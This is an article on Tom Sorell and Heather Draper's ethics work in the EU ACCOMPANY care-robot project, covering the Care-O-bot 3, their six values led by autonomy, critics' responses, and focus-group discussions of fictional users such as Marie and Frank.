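# Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's ethics work in the EU ACCOMPANY care-robot project

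## The ACCOMPANY project and the place of its ethicists

ACCOMPANY ("Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years") was a European research project that ran from 1 October 2011 to 30 September 2014. Its engineers adapted an existing care robot, the Care-O-bot 3, as a companion to help frail older people go on living in their own homes. Two philosophers, Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, worked alongside the engineers. They had to propose the values that such a robot should serve, ask older people and their carers about those values, and use the answers to advise on how to design the robot and on what terms to place it in someone's home.

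In *Phase one scenarios and report on system functionality*, Bedaf and Gelderblom (2012) gave familiar reasons for the project, pointing to families who are less able or less inclined to care for ageing relatives and to a growing shortage of care staff. They also complained that although hundreds of projects in their field had developed robot functions over the previous decades, very few robots had reached the market, and that developers had mostly picked tasks because a robot could do them rather than because anyone needed them done.

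ACCOMPANY began by asking people what threatened their independence. In the Netherlands, the UK and France, 113 people took part in a first round of group discussions: older people, formal (paid) carers and informal carers (unpaid relatives or neighbours). Participants often mentioned preparing meals but did not rank it as a severe threat, because delivery services and microwave meals had more or less solved the problem. All three kinds of participant gave priority to self-care, mobility and isolation.

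### Partners and money

The project cost €4,825,535, of which the EU paid €3,653,929 through its Seventh Framework Programme for research, according to *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The University of Hertfordshire coordinated the project, which began with seven partners. The universities of Twente and Warwick joined on 1 October 2012, bringing the total to nine partners in five countries. The table shows the partners' main work and the EU contributions listed in ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report*.

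| Partner | Country | Main work | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Hertfordshire | UK | Coordination; the robot's memory, control and teaching software; test home in Hatfield | €1,236,756 |
| Fraunhofer IPA | Germany | The robot itself; integration of everyone's software; recognition of objects and faces | €612,299 |
| University of Amsterdam | Netherlands | Tracking people and recognising their activities | €360,860 |
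| MADoPA | France | Trials of usage; economic model; test home in Troyes | €343,880 |
| Hogeschool Zuyd | Netherlands | Users' needs and scenarios; test home in Heerlen | €339,331 |
| University of Siena | Italy | Tablet interface and expressive behaviour | €332,313 |
| University of Twente | Netherlands | Acceptance of the robot over time | €229,477 |
| University of Birmingham | UK | Ethics | €121,918 |
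| University of Warwick | UK | Ethics | €77,096 |

Birmingham and Warwick together received about €199,000, or 5.4% of the EU's funding for the project. The ethics work had more resources than this, because other partners recruited and ran many of the discussion groups it drew on. Zuyd overspent its evaluation budget partly because of these groups.

### What the robot could do

The Care-O-bot 3 is a mobile machine with an arm and a tray. The original tray was also a touchscreen, so nobody could enter a command while a glass stood on it, and its fixed height was awkward for anyone sitting down or using a wheelchair. ACCOMPANY's *Project Periodic Report* describes a replacement that Fraunhofer designed in the first year. The new tray could change height and turn over. One side carried objects and the other held a tablet that the user could remove.

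The robot also depended heavily on the home around it. Hertfordshire already had a smart home in Hatfield, the Robot House, and the partners reproduced its set-up in Heerlen and Troyes. Ceiling cameras tracked where people were, but they captured mostly hair and clothes, so the robot used its own cameras to recognise faces. Other sensors registered events such as someone opening the fridge. All the data went into a central database. When the data met a rule's conditions, the control software made the matching behaviour available, and a scheduler ran the available behaviour with the highest priority. A separate planner used the user's preferences to rank the spots from which the robot might approach, then sent it to the best one it could reach. In 132 trials at the Robot House, the robot reached the user every time.

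In the second year's scenario, for example, if the user had not drunk anything for a while, the tablet moved the need for a drink to the top of the screen and offered to fetch one *with* the user. The robot could have brought the drink by itself, but the engineers wanted the user to get up, because the project aimed at what its members called re-ablement, the regaining of a lost skill. A robot that coaxes people to get up raises ethical questions that a robot that only brings them drinks does not.

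Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, gave a fuller list of what they understood the robot could do. It could fetch and carry household objects on command, remind the user of a visit or a doctor's appointment, track the user's location and perhaps register a fall. It offered video calls and internet access through the tablet. It could learn a routine, so that a person who woke at nine would not get a morning drink at seven. It could tell the user from other people in the house and give the user's orders more weight than a visitor's. This priority fitted the project's basic choice to build the robot for the older person and not as a stand-in for the family or the care service.

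Some of this was still only a possibility in 2012. Draper and Sorell wrote that the robot could "in principle" help someone stand up or brace them as they walked. Two years later the consortium still listed help with getting up among the features of a product it might one day sell. By then the robot could accompany a person by moving to the same place in a shared room.

Hertfordshire also added two functions that affected the user's control and privacy more directly. One let users, relatives or carers teach the robot new behaviours without programming. The other stored time-stamped pictures of what the robot had been doing, grouped by activity, to aid the user's memory. The developers expected that carers, family and technicians might look through these pictures too.

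The partners developed the system through three scenarios, one for each year of the project. Each scenario was a stretch of home life that the robot had to handle without remote control, and each year's version added functions to the last. Older people and carers tried the second year's version in the three test homes. The third, which included a karaoke game, was used for a final showcase at Fraunhofer in Stuttgart.

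According to ACCOMPANY's final report, the machine was still far from working as a stand-alone service robot in an older person's daily life. During the French trials, Fraunhofer kept staff on site and gave further support remotely, and the robot's arm needed repair in January 2014 and again in February. Draper and Sorell were therefore writing about an existing robot but also, much of the time, about what it might become.

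### The intended user

Zuyd and its partners recruited older participants who were aged 60 or over, lived at home and received home care. Their mean age in the first round was 78. Draper and Sorell defined the user more narrowly, and much of the later argument depends on their definition. Their user is physically frail but mentally competent, and meets the legal standards for making a will, signing a contract or deciding about their own welfare. *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) adds that this person has lived independently until now and could not continue to do so without extra support.

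The restriction makes it much easier to argue that the user should be in charge. It also excludes many of the people a care service would think of first, and the rest of the consortium did not keep to it strictly. Hertfordshire's researchers suggested that the picture memory could help people with early dementia, and the French evaluators listed Alzheimer's disease among the circumstances that favoured introducing the robot. Draper and Sorell's conclusions rest on the user's ability to decide, so they do not automatically apply to such users.

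### Draper, Sorell and Work Package 6

Draper's background was in biomedical ethics, and Sorell had written on Hobbes, moral theory and the ethics of surveillance. They had worked together before. In 2002 they published an article on the responsibilities of patients, and in 2012 another on telecare, the alarms, sensors and video links that let people receive care at a distance. In that article they asked whether such monitoring amounts to objectionable surveillance, a question that also arises when the monitoring device is a mobile robot.

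Draper was principal investigator for Birmingham's part of ACCOMPANY and Sorell was co-investigator. Their October 2012 report lists both under Birmingham. By 2014 Sorell was listed under Warwick, which had presumably joined the consortium because he moved there. He was "working alone" at Warwick, according to ACCOMPANY's final report, and went over his planned hours because the discussion data took so long to go through. Birmingham hired a research fellow, Simon Jenkins, for two months to help with the data and with publications.

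EU projects divide their work into numbered work packages, each with its own tasks and partners. ACCOMPANY had eight, and ethics shared the sixth, "Evaluation and ethical issues", with two other lines of research. Twente led studies of which roles suit a robot and how people's acceptance of it changes over weeks of living with it. MADoPA led the usage trials, in which older people and their carers tried the system in the test homes. The package had seven deliverables, which are reports or products that a project must give the Commission by a set month. Three of them came from the ethics work.

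Work Package 6 was part of the project's evaluation branch, while four other packages developed the technology. This grouped the ethics work with the studies of whether people liked the robot and left it less directly connected to the engineers who decided what the robot did. But it also let Draper and Sorell use the panels of older people and carers that their partners had already assembled, a resource few philosophers writing about care robots had.

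Research-ethics approval was handled separately. Before running experiments on people, each partner had to satisfy the rules of its own country or institution, and the consortium kept the records under Work Package 8, project management. Hertfordshire applied to its university committee, Zuyd to a regional medical committee, and MADoPA to a French national committee on health data. These committees protect study participants. Draper and Sorell took on questions that the committees do not settle, such as whether a care robot may nag its owner or report a fall that the owner would rather keep quiet. Their own study also needed approval, which Birmingham's committee gave on 16 January 2013 for three discussion groups with 21 older people.

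### Three tasks and their timetable

In its project description on CORDIS, the consortium promised to "specify and benchmark design and ethical guidelines" for service robots for older people. Three tasks covered the ethical guidelines.

Task T6.4 was to identify the values. Draper and Sorell delivered the result, D6.2, on 10 October 2012. They proposed six values, with autonomy foremost, and ended the document with stories and questions for use in the next task.

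In T6.7, older people and formal and informal carers discussed those stories in the third of the project's five planned rounds of focus groups. The round was scheduled for month 15, December 2012, but the date of Birmingham's approval means that the groups there met in January 2013 at the earliest. The four stories describe fictional users in conflict with their robots or their relatives, and are separate from the three yearly scenarios that the engineers built. The analysis, D6.4, went to the Commission on 15 May 2014, about seventeen months after the planned date of the groups.

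In T6.8 Draper and Sorell revisited the six values in light of what participants had said. They set out the results in D6.6, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, dated 8 October 2014. The title is much more modest than the promise to specify and benchmark.

These dates fit poorly with the engineers' schedule. *Assistive technology design and development for acceptable robotics companions for ageing years*, a December 2013 paper by Amirabdollahian, Op Den Akker and colleagues, including Draper and Sorell, presented users' views on conflicts between values as something to consider in the cycles of design. But the developers completed their third and last phase of technical work on 31 March 2014. The analysis of the focus groups came six weeks after that, and the final version of the framework eight days after the project had ended. Birmingham and Warwick also spent nearly two-thirds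 of their money in the third year, while the project as a whole spent about 43%. Any changes the ethics work made to the Care-O-bot 3 during ACCOMPANY therefore had to come mostly through the values proposed in 2012, the partners' regular meetings, or the colleagues who had sat in on the focus groups.

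## Choosing the values the robot should serve

Before proposing any values, Draper and Sorell asked whether an older person living alone needed a robot at all. Older people in Britain could already get wearable alarms, sensors for smoke, floods and falls, and pillboxes that helped them take their tablets on time. Relatives could check on them over Skype with a webcam instead of travelling. All of this cost far less than a Care-O-bot 3, so anyone recommending the robot had to show what it added.

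### What a robot adds

Draper and Sorell's main answer was presence, meaning the quality of a thing in the room that makes a person no longer feel alone. A mop or a newspaper can be in the room without having it. They wrote that a child will probably feel alone in a familiar bed but not with a cuddly toy, even one worn to a lump of cloth by years of handling. They thought a television lacked presence because people interact with others through it, not with the set itself. A robot that comes over and stays while its owner watches a programme can have presence even when nobody is calling.

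Presence is a weak argument for Care-O-bot 3 in particular, because much simpler machines have it too. Draper and Sorell's example was Paro, a fur-covered robot seal that moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when someone pets it. If loneliness were the only problem, Paro and regular video calls might be enough. Care-O-bot 3's advantage was that it combined fetching and carrying with starting interactions itself and monitoring its user from close by. Close monitoring might bring help sooner than a sensor reporting to a distant call centre.

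In a report their project was required to submit to its funder, Draper and Sorell wrote that they were "not convinced" that Care-O-bot was the right form for machine-assisted care, especially given its costs and low capabilities at the time. They thought a mixture of ordinary telecare and simple single-purpose robots was more likely, and added that a multi-function robot might have no advantage over such a mixture once cost was considered.

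The report became a journal article, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014), which changed the tone more than the verdict. Sorell and Draper opened more warmly, arguing that social robots "commendably integrate" the functions of useful telecare devices. They moved the warning about price from the main text to the last footnote, but there they called cost an extremely important consideration, and they kept the "not convinced" sentence almost word for word. They also stated that a companion robot must have presence but needs far more than presence to count as a carer. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and critic of care robots, cited the article's scepticism in *Robots in aged care* (2015) to support his view that handrails, alarm pendants and laptops will usually do the job better and more cheaply.

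### Monitoring and "Big Brother"

People may object to being monitored from close by. Some telecare users disliked the feeling that "Big Brother" was watching them. Draper and Sorell replied that security services watch people to collect evidence against them for the sake of the public or the state, whereas telecare operators watch people with their consent and for their own benefit. A telecare alert brings a rescuer or a doctor. In their earlier article, *Telecare, surveillance and the welfare state* (2012), they argued that the main danger of telecare was deeper isolation for people who were already alone, rather than intrusion.

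This answers the charge that telecare resembles a police state, but not the objection of someone who simply dislikes being watched, however kind the watcher. To address that objection, Draper and Sorell considered who has control. An alarm pendant leaves the wearer to judge whether a fall is an emergency. A sensor can alert the householder, rather than a call centre, that the bath is overflowing or that she has not taken her tablets, and she remains free not to take them. Draper and Sorell preferred such devices for competent people because the devices monitor hazards rather than the householder. They would allow outside monitoring while she was asleep or ill, or when she chose to hand over control, but they ruled out remote tracking of a competent person's comings and goings.

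Care-O-bot 3 fits this preference badly because it had to follow its user around to be useful. It therefore matters a great deal whether the information it gathers leaves the house. In another article, *Telecare, remote monitoring and care*, Sorell and Draper warn that a growing flow of information from users to carers can undermine the independence that monitoring was meant to protect.

Much also depends on consent. In a footnote to the 2012 report, Draper and Sorell worried that older people might one day face a choice of "this or nothing" and would then no longer be agreeing willingly. The 2014 article leaves this worry out and puts the whole reply to the Big Brother charge in a footnote.

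### Six values and the case for autonomy

To find their values, Draper and Sorell worked from seven concerns that the philosopher Shannon Vallor had collected from the literature in 2011. These included loss of privacy, loss of human contact, deception, and the treatment of older people as problems for technology to solve. ACCOMPANY, they wrote, mainly addressed the concern that robots might either widen or restrict people's capabilities, freedom, autonomy and dignity. They proposed six values:

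- autonomy: being able to set one's own goals in life and choose the means to them;
- independence: being able to carry out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement: having, or being able to get, the means to carry them out;
- safety: being able to avoid pain or harm without difficulty;
- privacy: being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices with nobody watching;
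- social connectedness: keeping in regular touch with friends and loved ones, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

Sorell and Draper illustrated the difference between autonomy and independence with a sailor. A man who freely chooses a life at sea is autonomous, but if he can only sail when a shipping company hires him, he is not independent. For that, he would need his own boat. Similarly, an older person whose robot belongs to the local council gains enablement but not full independence, because she relies on the council's property.

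Every definition except the one for safety mentions the person's goals or choices. Draper and Sorell had therefore built autonomy into most of the list before they ranked the values, and safety was the only value that seriously competed with it for priority.

Sorell and Draper's argument for ranking autonomy first starts from how people treat the middle-aged. If a middle-aged man becomes involved with someone his family dislikes, their disapproval does not settle what he should do, even if he depends on his daughter for meals and laundry. Anyone who would treat an older woman differently has to show that something about old age makes her less able to lead her own life. Poor mobility is not enough, because a younger person who can hardly walk after an accident keeps the right to decide. Ordinary forgetfulness is not enough either, since plenty of younger people are forgetful. Cognitive impairment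 would make a difference, but the project's intended user does not have it, so she keeps the right to make her own mistakes and take the consequences.

Sorell and Draper spelled out the assumption behind this in 2014. They held that all six values belong to ordinary able-bodied adult life, and proposed extending them to later life unless there were reasons not to. They granted that isolation and physical decline might be such reasons, unless a technology could compensate for them. It is odd to rely on that possibility in an article that calls the robot's capabilities meagre. The argument about the middle-aged man does not need this appeal to technology and is stronger without it.

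Sorell and Draper called autonomy the "organizing value" of the framework. It normally takes priority when values conflict. It also limits which values can be added, since a new value must either be consistent with autonomy or have its own moral grounding. This limit is loose, because a value such as fairness to carers surely has its own moral grounding.

### When the values conflict

Draper and Sorell did not think autonomy should always prevail. They discussed a case from Amanda and Noel Sharkey in which a user tells a lifting robot to drop her over the side of a high balcony. They argued that the robot should not comply even if the request is competent and fully autonomous, because the robot would not normally be able to tell that it was. They added that people would expect a human helper who respected autonomy to refuse as well, since death ends the exercise of autonomy. A robot with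 better judgement might one day overcome the first objection, but the second would still apply.

Sorell and Draper set a high threshold for overriding the user. In 2012 Draper and Sorell thought autonomy might outweigh safety when the worst result was minor harm to the user herself. In 2014 Sorell and Draper extended this to harm that was "not-so-minor but tolerable and survivable". They accepted that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but feared that a cautious safety regime would leave an older person with no autonomy. In their view, if she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, that is her decision. They concluded that the user should be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use the frame, and perhaps switch them on again later.

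The bruise example is too simple, because when a 90-year-old decides to get up without her walking frame, nobody knows whether she will stay upright, bruise herself or break a hip. Draper and Sorell's threshold concerns how severe the harm is, and they gave no rule for a small chance of severe harm. Their comparison with younger adults still helps, because younger adults such as motorcyclists routinely take such risks, but it does not specify where an engineer should set the limit.

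The privacy rule is that the robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders or let anyone in without permission. It may still act on what it detects. If a flood sensor goes off, for example, the robot or the smart home can cut the water supply and ask the user what to do next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine her autonomy unless she was incapacitated. In 2014 Sorell and Draper added that privacy matters because people who are alone can find out what they can no longer manage, and plan around it, without being watched. Yet both versions also allow that a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that a competent user may decide for herself what counts as an emergency, and they gave no test for telling the two situations apart.

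Social connectedness is good for people's health, but it can also give busybodies more power to interfere. Draper and Sorell therefore wanted the user to choose her own company, and accepted that someone who disliked everyone available might understandably choose isolation.

Sorell and Draper had the most trouble with enablement. A physiotherapist may coax and even bully a patient into repeating an uncomfortable movement, and the patient may be glad of it afterwards. They suggested that whether a robot could do the same might depend on what the user had agreed to when it arrived. They also noted that a health service can take back a single-purpose exercise device that nobody uses, but taking back a care robot because its user will not exercise also removes everything else it does for her.

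Sorell and Draper changed their minds, or at least their wording, on whether a robot may refuse a task that the user could do herself. According to the 2012 report, developers who built in such refusals "would not be working with the autonomy" of the users, but in the 2014 article they would not necessarily be working against it. The article does not explain the change. The change matters a good deal for the ACCOMPANY robot, because its engineers wanted people to get up and help fetch their own drinks. Under the 2012 wording, the robot may encourage the user to come along but must fetch the drink if she says no, whereas the 2014 wording leaves room for it to refuse.

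### Companion, servant, carer or enabler

The choice is difficult partly because the robot could fill several roles, and people expect different conduct in each. Draper and Sorell wrote that, as a companion, the robot resembled the paid companions of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived with their employers and were something between a friend and a servant. The employer's wishes counted for nearly everything, but good manners forbade being unduly rude to a companion, and Siena's engineers had something similar in mind for the robot.

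A servant does as he is told and keeps the household's business private. Draper and Sorell liked the comparison's implication that the user controls the robot, but they pointed out that servants traditionally did what their employers would not do, while the robot was for things its user could not do. Nurses and care assistants have their own views about how much help to give and in what form, and the patient sometimes has to fit in with them. A friend who helps is closer to an equal, and one should not order a friend about. An enabler has knowledge or skill that the other person lacks, which raises the question of who gives way when they disagree.

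If a user falls, gets up unhurt and wants nobody to know, a good servant would say nothing, but a good nurse might well tell someone. Draper and Sorell held that autonomy should prevail when the norms of these roles conflict, so in this case the robot should act as the servant would. But a robot meant to keep people active also serves some of a nurse's purposes, so designers cannot settle how it should behave just by choosing a role for it.

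### Is the framework too individualistic?

Draper and Sorell themselves raised the serious objection that their framework protects older people from interfering carers but takes little account of the carers' hard work and sacrifice. Perhaps an older person's autonomy should count for less the more her care restricts other people's choices. She might then have less freedom to take risks that could leave her more dependent, and the robot might send her carers more reports.

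Sorell and Draper were not persuaded, and replied that they were designing a robot, not settling what is fair to carers in general. Their user was mentally competent and only moderately disabled, so they said the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence "does not arise". They accepted that carers might have a right to know some things and to veto some decisions, but thought the burden of proof generally lay with carers.

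The reply works only while the user stays in that condition. Frail people often get worse, and Draper and Sorell described the robot as a semi-permanent fixture in the home. A daughter who could reasonably accept her mother's risks in the first year may be lifting her out of bed by the third. Conflict is likely enough even within the chosen group that Jenkins and Draper later examined tensions between older people and their carers over using the robot as a monitor, in *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (2015).

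In the 2012 report, Draper and Sorell suggested a different arrangement for people with dementia, who they thought might need outside monitoring straight away. "Where autonomy is absent it cannot be undermined," they wrote. This does not cover someone with early dementia, who can still decide some things. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) tried to address such cases with a relational idea of autonomy, in which other people help to make a person's choices her own. Relatives who know what she has valued can speak for her when she no longer can, provided they set their own interests aside and can justify their decisions. Kropf limited his proposals for robots to the early stages of dementia and counted Care-O-bot among the suitable machines.

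Kropf's account covers people whom Draper and Sorell left out, but it also gives families a larger say, a drawback Draper and Sorell would have noticed. Their standard example of a threat to autonomy was a family that disapproves of an older person's friend and suspects the friend of wanting money. The members of such a family may sincerely believe that they are speaking for the older person.

### Recognition, dignity and kinds of care

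Sparrow's criticism was broader. He imagined a windowless nursing home staffed entirely by robots, where the residents seem happy and no outsider has set foot for five years. He called it a dystopia because the residents lack recognition and respect, which only other people can supply. Recognition means being acknowledged as a particular and valued member of a community, and respect means having one's ends count equally with everyone else's. He named ACCOMPANY as a notable example of efforts to build robots for aged care. He granted that the most plausible argument for such projects was the hope of enhancing older people's autonomy, for which he cited Sorell and Draper among others.

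He then gave three reasons to think it is weaker than it looks. A person who freely chooses robot care still loses recognition, and may be worse off as a result. People also choose from what is available, so if governments spend on robots instead of care workers' wages, an older person may have to choose between a robot and no help. Finally, designers decide which activities a robot supports, which gives well-funded engineers power over isolated people.

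Draper and Sorell can accept the point about recognition, since they never held that competent adults always choose what is best for them. The point about options is harder to answer, because it predicts the "this or nothing" choice they had worried about in a footnote, and a framework for designing robots can't change care budgets. They had partly anticipated the point about designers by insisting that engineers consult older people and not assume they know better. But they also allowed features that older people "don't want or don't want much" if there was a therapeutic reason and developers had consulted groups of older people and listened to them. Sparrow could fairly reply that this leaves the final decision with the designers.

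Presence has also drawn criticism. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, had already called it unethical to substitute robot "simulacra" for genuine social interaction. The example of the cuddly toy partly answers this criticism, because a child can take comfort from a toy without believing that it is alive. However, the 2014 article describes Care-O-bot 3 as appearing to take an interest in what its user was doing, which goes further than a toy. According to Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Deception*, Sorell and Draper later counted a robot as deceptive only where its design misleads people. The Sharkeys had treated any effort to promote the illusion of a mental life as deceptive.

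Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and human dignity*, used a different framework, the capability approach, which assesses a life by what a person is actually able to do and be. She used it to identify where robots would expand an older person's options and where they would restrict them. Sorell and Draper rejected this approach in a footnote to their own article in the same journal volume. They argued that Martha Nussbaum's version inherits from Aristotle an idea of human flourishing that favours certain stages of life and suits old age badly. Sharkey also thought the approach needed adapting for later life. Sorell and Draper's objection applies to their own work too, because they started from the life of able-bodied adults in their prime.

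Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, proposed looking at the activity first. A robot may take over goal-directed activities, whose point is a result outside the activity. Other activities are practice-oriented, and much of their point lies in doing them. Collecting urine from children on chemotherapy exposes nurses to toxins and has a clear external goal, so a robot could collect the sample while a nurse stayed nearby and remained responsible. Lifting someone out of bed is harder to classify, because it moves her to a wheelchair but also lets a carer look her in the eye, check her condition and earn her trust.

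Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe objected to judging robots by one prominent consideration such as autonomy. But in the lifting case, they found both descriptions legitimate and left the choice to the older person, at least at home. In a nursing home, they thought, shared rules and staff responsibilities must limit what residents can demand. So they still rely on autonomy to settle disagreements about what an activity is for. Their distinction also clarifies the problem of the drink, because fetching it is goal-directed for a thirsty user, while engineers who want her to keep walking see the trip to the kitchen as much of the point.

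Recent work has mostly widened the range of values without ranking them. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, combines care ethics with the capability approach and other theories, on the ground that a single ethical perspective misses much of what people care about. Other researchers cite Draper and Sorell on narrower points, as *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* does on the risk of isolation. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (2026), Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues reviewed 248 publications and sorted the hazards and opportunities they found into 60 main categories. They did not weigh these against each other, because ethicists have no accepted method for combining such arguments, and left that to the people deciding whether to use the robots.

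## Testing the values in 21 focus groups

Draper and Sorell had taken their six values from philosophy and the robot's purposes, but they did not think this was enough. In 2012 they wrote that the common sense of philosophers and technologists might be a bad guide to what older people need or prefer. They had told engineers to consult older people, and they applied the same rule to their own framework.

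The researchers expected participants to be unfamiliar with the robot and unused to abstract questions such as whether autonomy matters more than safety, so they wrote the four stories and asked what should happen in each. They chose group discussions over interviews so that participants could react to one another's views. Draper and Sorell (2017) explain in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* that they did not show participants the framework, to see whether people would appeal to the same values and rank them in the same way.

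That article gives the main results. CORDIS does not list the full analysis, D6.4, among the project's public documents, but Draper and Sorell summarised it in their final framework report. The team also published several papers on parts of the data.

### Who took part

Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, give the number of groups in each country, with participants in brackets:

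| Country | Older people | Informal carers | Formal carers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 (19) | 3 (15) | 3 (18) | 9 (52) |
| Netherlands | 2 (10) | 2 (11) | 2 (14) | 6 (35) |
| UK | 4 (26) | 1 (4) | 1 (6) | 6 (36) |
| Total | 9 (55) | 6 (30) | 6 (38) | 21 (123) |

The groups were unevenly spread because MADoPA ran three of each kind, Zuyd two and Hertfordshire one, as the project had planned. Jenkins and Draper explain that Birmingham then added three groups of older people that were not planned in the funding application. Only ten British carers took part.

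Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) describe the recruitment in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, and count one fewer Dutch formal carer. The partners found most participants through care organisations, while Birmingham used a university panel, the Birmingham 1000 Elders. Older participants had to meet the project's usual conditions and show no cognitive decline. The team waived the minimum age for a Dutch woman of 42 whose illness gave her problems similar to those of the older participants. Informal carers had to be looking after an older person every week, or have done so within the past year. The formal carers included care workers, nurses, psychologists and managers of care facilities.

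The older people in Birmingham had never worked with the project or seen its robot, so the facilitators showed them a short video of it. The other participants had taken part in ACCOMPANY's earlier discussion groups or user tests. Bedaf and colleagues found no major differences between the older people in Birmingham and those elsewhere. But none of the participants had lived with a Care-O-bot 3, and doing so might have changed their views far more than a test session.

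Women made up 79% of the participants, and dominant speakers drowned out others in some groups. Bedaf and colleagues nevertheless thought the participants could be seen as representative of the general population. That is hard to accept, because they were volunteers and many had already given their time to a robot project. Draper and Sorell were more careful, and declined to count opinions or generalise from them. When they write that "most" participants thought something, they are interpreting the discussions.

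The samples do not support comparisons between countries either. Bedaf and colleagues found no major national differences, but they could easily have missed some because they had only one British group of each kind of carer. In a conference paper on the older people's groups, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues noted that Dutch participants cared more about politeness to the robot, but their Dutch sample was only ten people.

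### From recordings to results

Facilitators at each centre ran the groups in the local language and followed a common topic guide. They explained a story, let people discuss it, and then asked prepared questions. Draper and Sorell also planned for the facilitators to press for reasons, ask about values missing from the list, and point out where someone's answers to different stories seemed inconsistent.

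The team transcribed all 21 discussions but could not afford to translate them all. It translated one French and one Dutch transcript for each kind of group, so Draper and Sorell had twelve to read in English, including the six British ones. They marked passages that matched one of the six values, added labels for anything else, and sorted the results into themes. Their French and Dutch colleagues then coded the other nine transcripts, looking for new themes and contrary evidence.

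The published accounts differ on how independent the first coding was. According to the 2017 article, Draper and Sorell coded the twelve transcripts separately, but according to the 2014 paper, Draper coded them and Sorell checked her work. Jenkins and Draper add that nobody formally measured agreement between the coders, and that the team chose transcripts for translation because they shared many themes with the others. This was a sensible way to get typical transcripts, but it left any unusual French or Dutch discussions to a single coder at each centre.

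Draper and Sorell concede that stories written to bring their own values into conflict "will almost certainly have biased the results". Other stories, such as one about a robot programmed to show affection, might have brought out other values. The coding also started from the same six values, so the study is better evidence of how people weigh them against each other than of whether the list is complete.

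The stories also made the robot more capable and more available than the real one. One character's robot helps him up after a fall, which Care-O-bot 3 could not yet do. No one in the stories has to share a robot or wait while it recharges. Draper and Sorell later thought that participants may have found it easier to reject a robot that resists commands because the characters did not have to share theirs.

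### Marie and the robot that might refuse

Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. Several times a day her robot suggests a walk to the window, but walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, so she stays in her chair. Her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drinks back, but Marie sends it alone. She likes being reminded to take her antibiotics but not to keep her leg up, and she sometimes puts the leg down so that her cat can sit on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving more, she says yes.

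Draper and Sorell wrote this story so that Marie's autonomy would conflict with her recovery and long-term independence, and her privacy with the nurse's interest in the truth. Facilitators asked whether the robot should turn off the television until she got up, whether it should refuse to fetch drinks unless she came along, and whether the nurse should be able to check the robot's data.

All three kinds of group strongly supported Marie's autonomy. They agreed that old age alone was no reason to take decisions away from someone, though they gave less weight to the wishes of people losing mental capacity. The older participants recognised Marie's behaviour, and one Dutch participant admitted, "I don't always do what they tell me to do." Most of them thought she should stay in control even if she chose badly.

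Participants in every group thought it useful for a robot to remind people about their medication, as long as it did not nag or interrupt a good film. They were less happy about a robot that tried to stop people smoking, drinking or sitting still. Opinions were mixed about the robot encouraging Marie to exercise. One participant in Hertfordshire, who had spent four months in a chair, said that people in that position need a lot of persuading to get up. A participant in Birmingham objected that the robot would not know whether Marie was having a bad day or had a hangover.

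Bedaf and colleagues looked more closely at whether the robot may disobey. Some older participants were adamant that it must never refuse a task. Others, and most informal carers, worried about safety, since Marie might go without water and become dehydrated. Formal carers saw a different danger. In their experience, clients who could do something themselves often said they were paying to have it done, and the carers expected them to treat a robot the same way.

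Bedaf and colleagues use the term "care gap" for the difference between what a person can do and what she must be able to do to live independently. They warned that a robot that does too much could widen this gap by letting her abilities decline, until the robot could no longer fill it. They concluded that participants would still put autonomy first, which would make a robot that resists commands unacceptable.

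It is less clear whether the older participants weighed this danger. Bedaf and colleagues report that independence never came up as a topic in the older people's groups, only among carers, but they also write that every group discussed the conflict between autonomy and independence. If the first statement is right, the older participants, who stood to lose their abilities, rejected the disobedient robot without discussing the main argument for it.

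### Frank and the fishing forum

Frank is 89 and uses the robot's tablet about once a month to talk with a childhood friend about fishing. The calls keep him cheerful for days. His daughter worries that the friend, who is older and in poor health, will die and leave Frank with nobody to talk to about fishing. She wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Frank says he is too old to make new friends. The conflict is between his autonomy and his social connectedness.

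Many participants wanted Frank to try the forum before he rejected it. An older participant in Birmingham suggested giving him "just a taste" and backing off if he disliked it. A French participant proposed pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum. Others were firmer about his right to refuse. When a Dutch facilitator asked whether it would matter if Frank came to enjoy the forum, one older participant hesitated, then said that Frank's opinion still should not be ignored.

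Some participants also questioned whether Frank had a problem. One knew three people in their nineties, two outgoing and one who would not go out, and said all three had always been that way. Many older participants doubted that online contacts could replace "real" ones. A French informal carer found this puzzling, because nobody calls a telephone conversation virtual, and a screen at least lets people see each other.

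Draper and Sorell describe the general attitude as autonomy-promoting paternalism, meaning that people may put some pressure on Frank for a limited time so that he can choose from experience, but he must be able to say no. Participants rejected coercion and accepted persuasion, but they counted tricks like the wrong button as persuasion. Moral philosophers usually think that deliberate deception undermines autonomy, so the participants' support for autonomy was weaker than it sounds. They protected Frank's final decision but were fairly relaxed about how his daughter might influence it.

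The three kinds of group preferred somewhat different methods. According to Draper and Sorell, older people looked for compromises and thought the older person's wishes should prevail if there were none. Informal carers relied on persuasion but expected to give in eventually. Formal carers talked about negotiating and were less willing to make concessions. The distinction between the first two groups is unclear, though, because Draper and Sorell attribute the wrong-button trick to an informal carer but label the quotation as coming from a group of older people.

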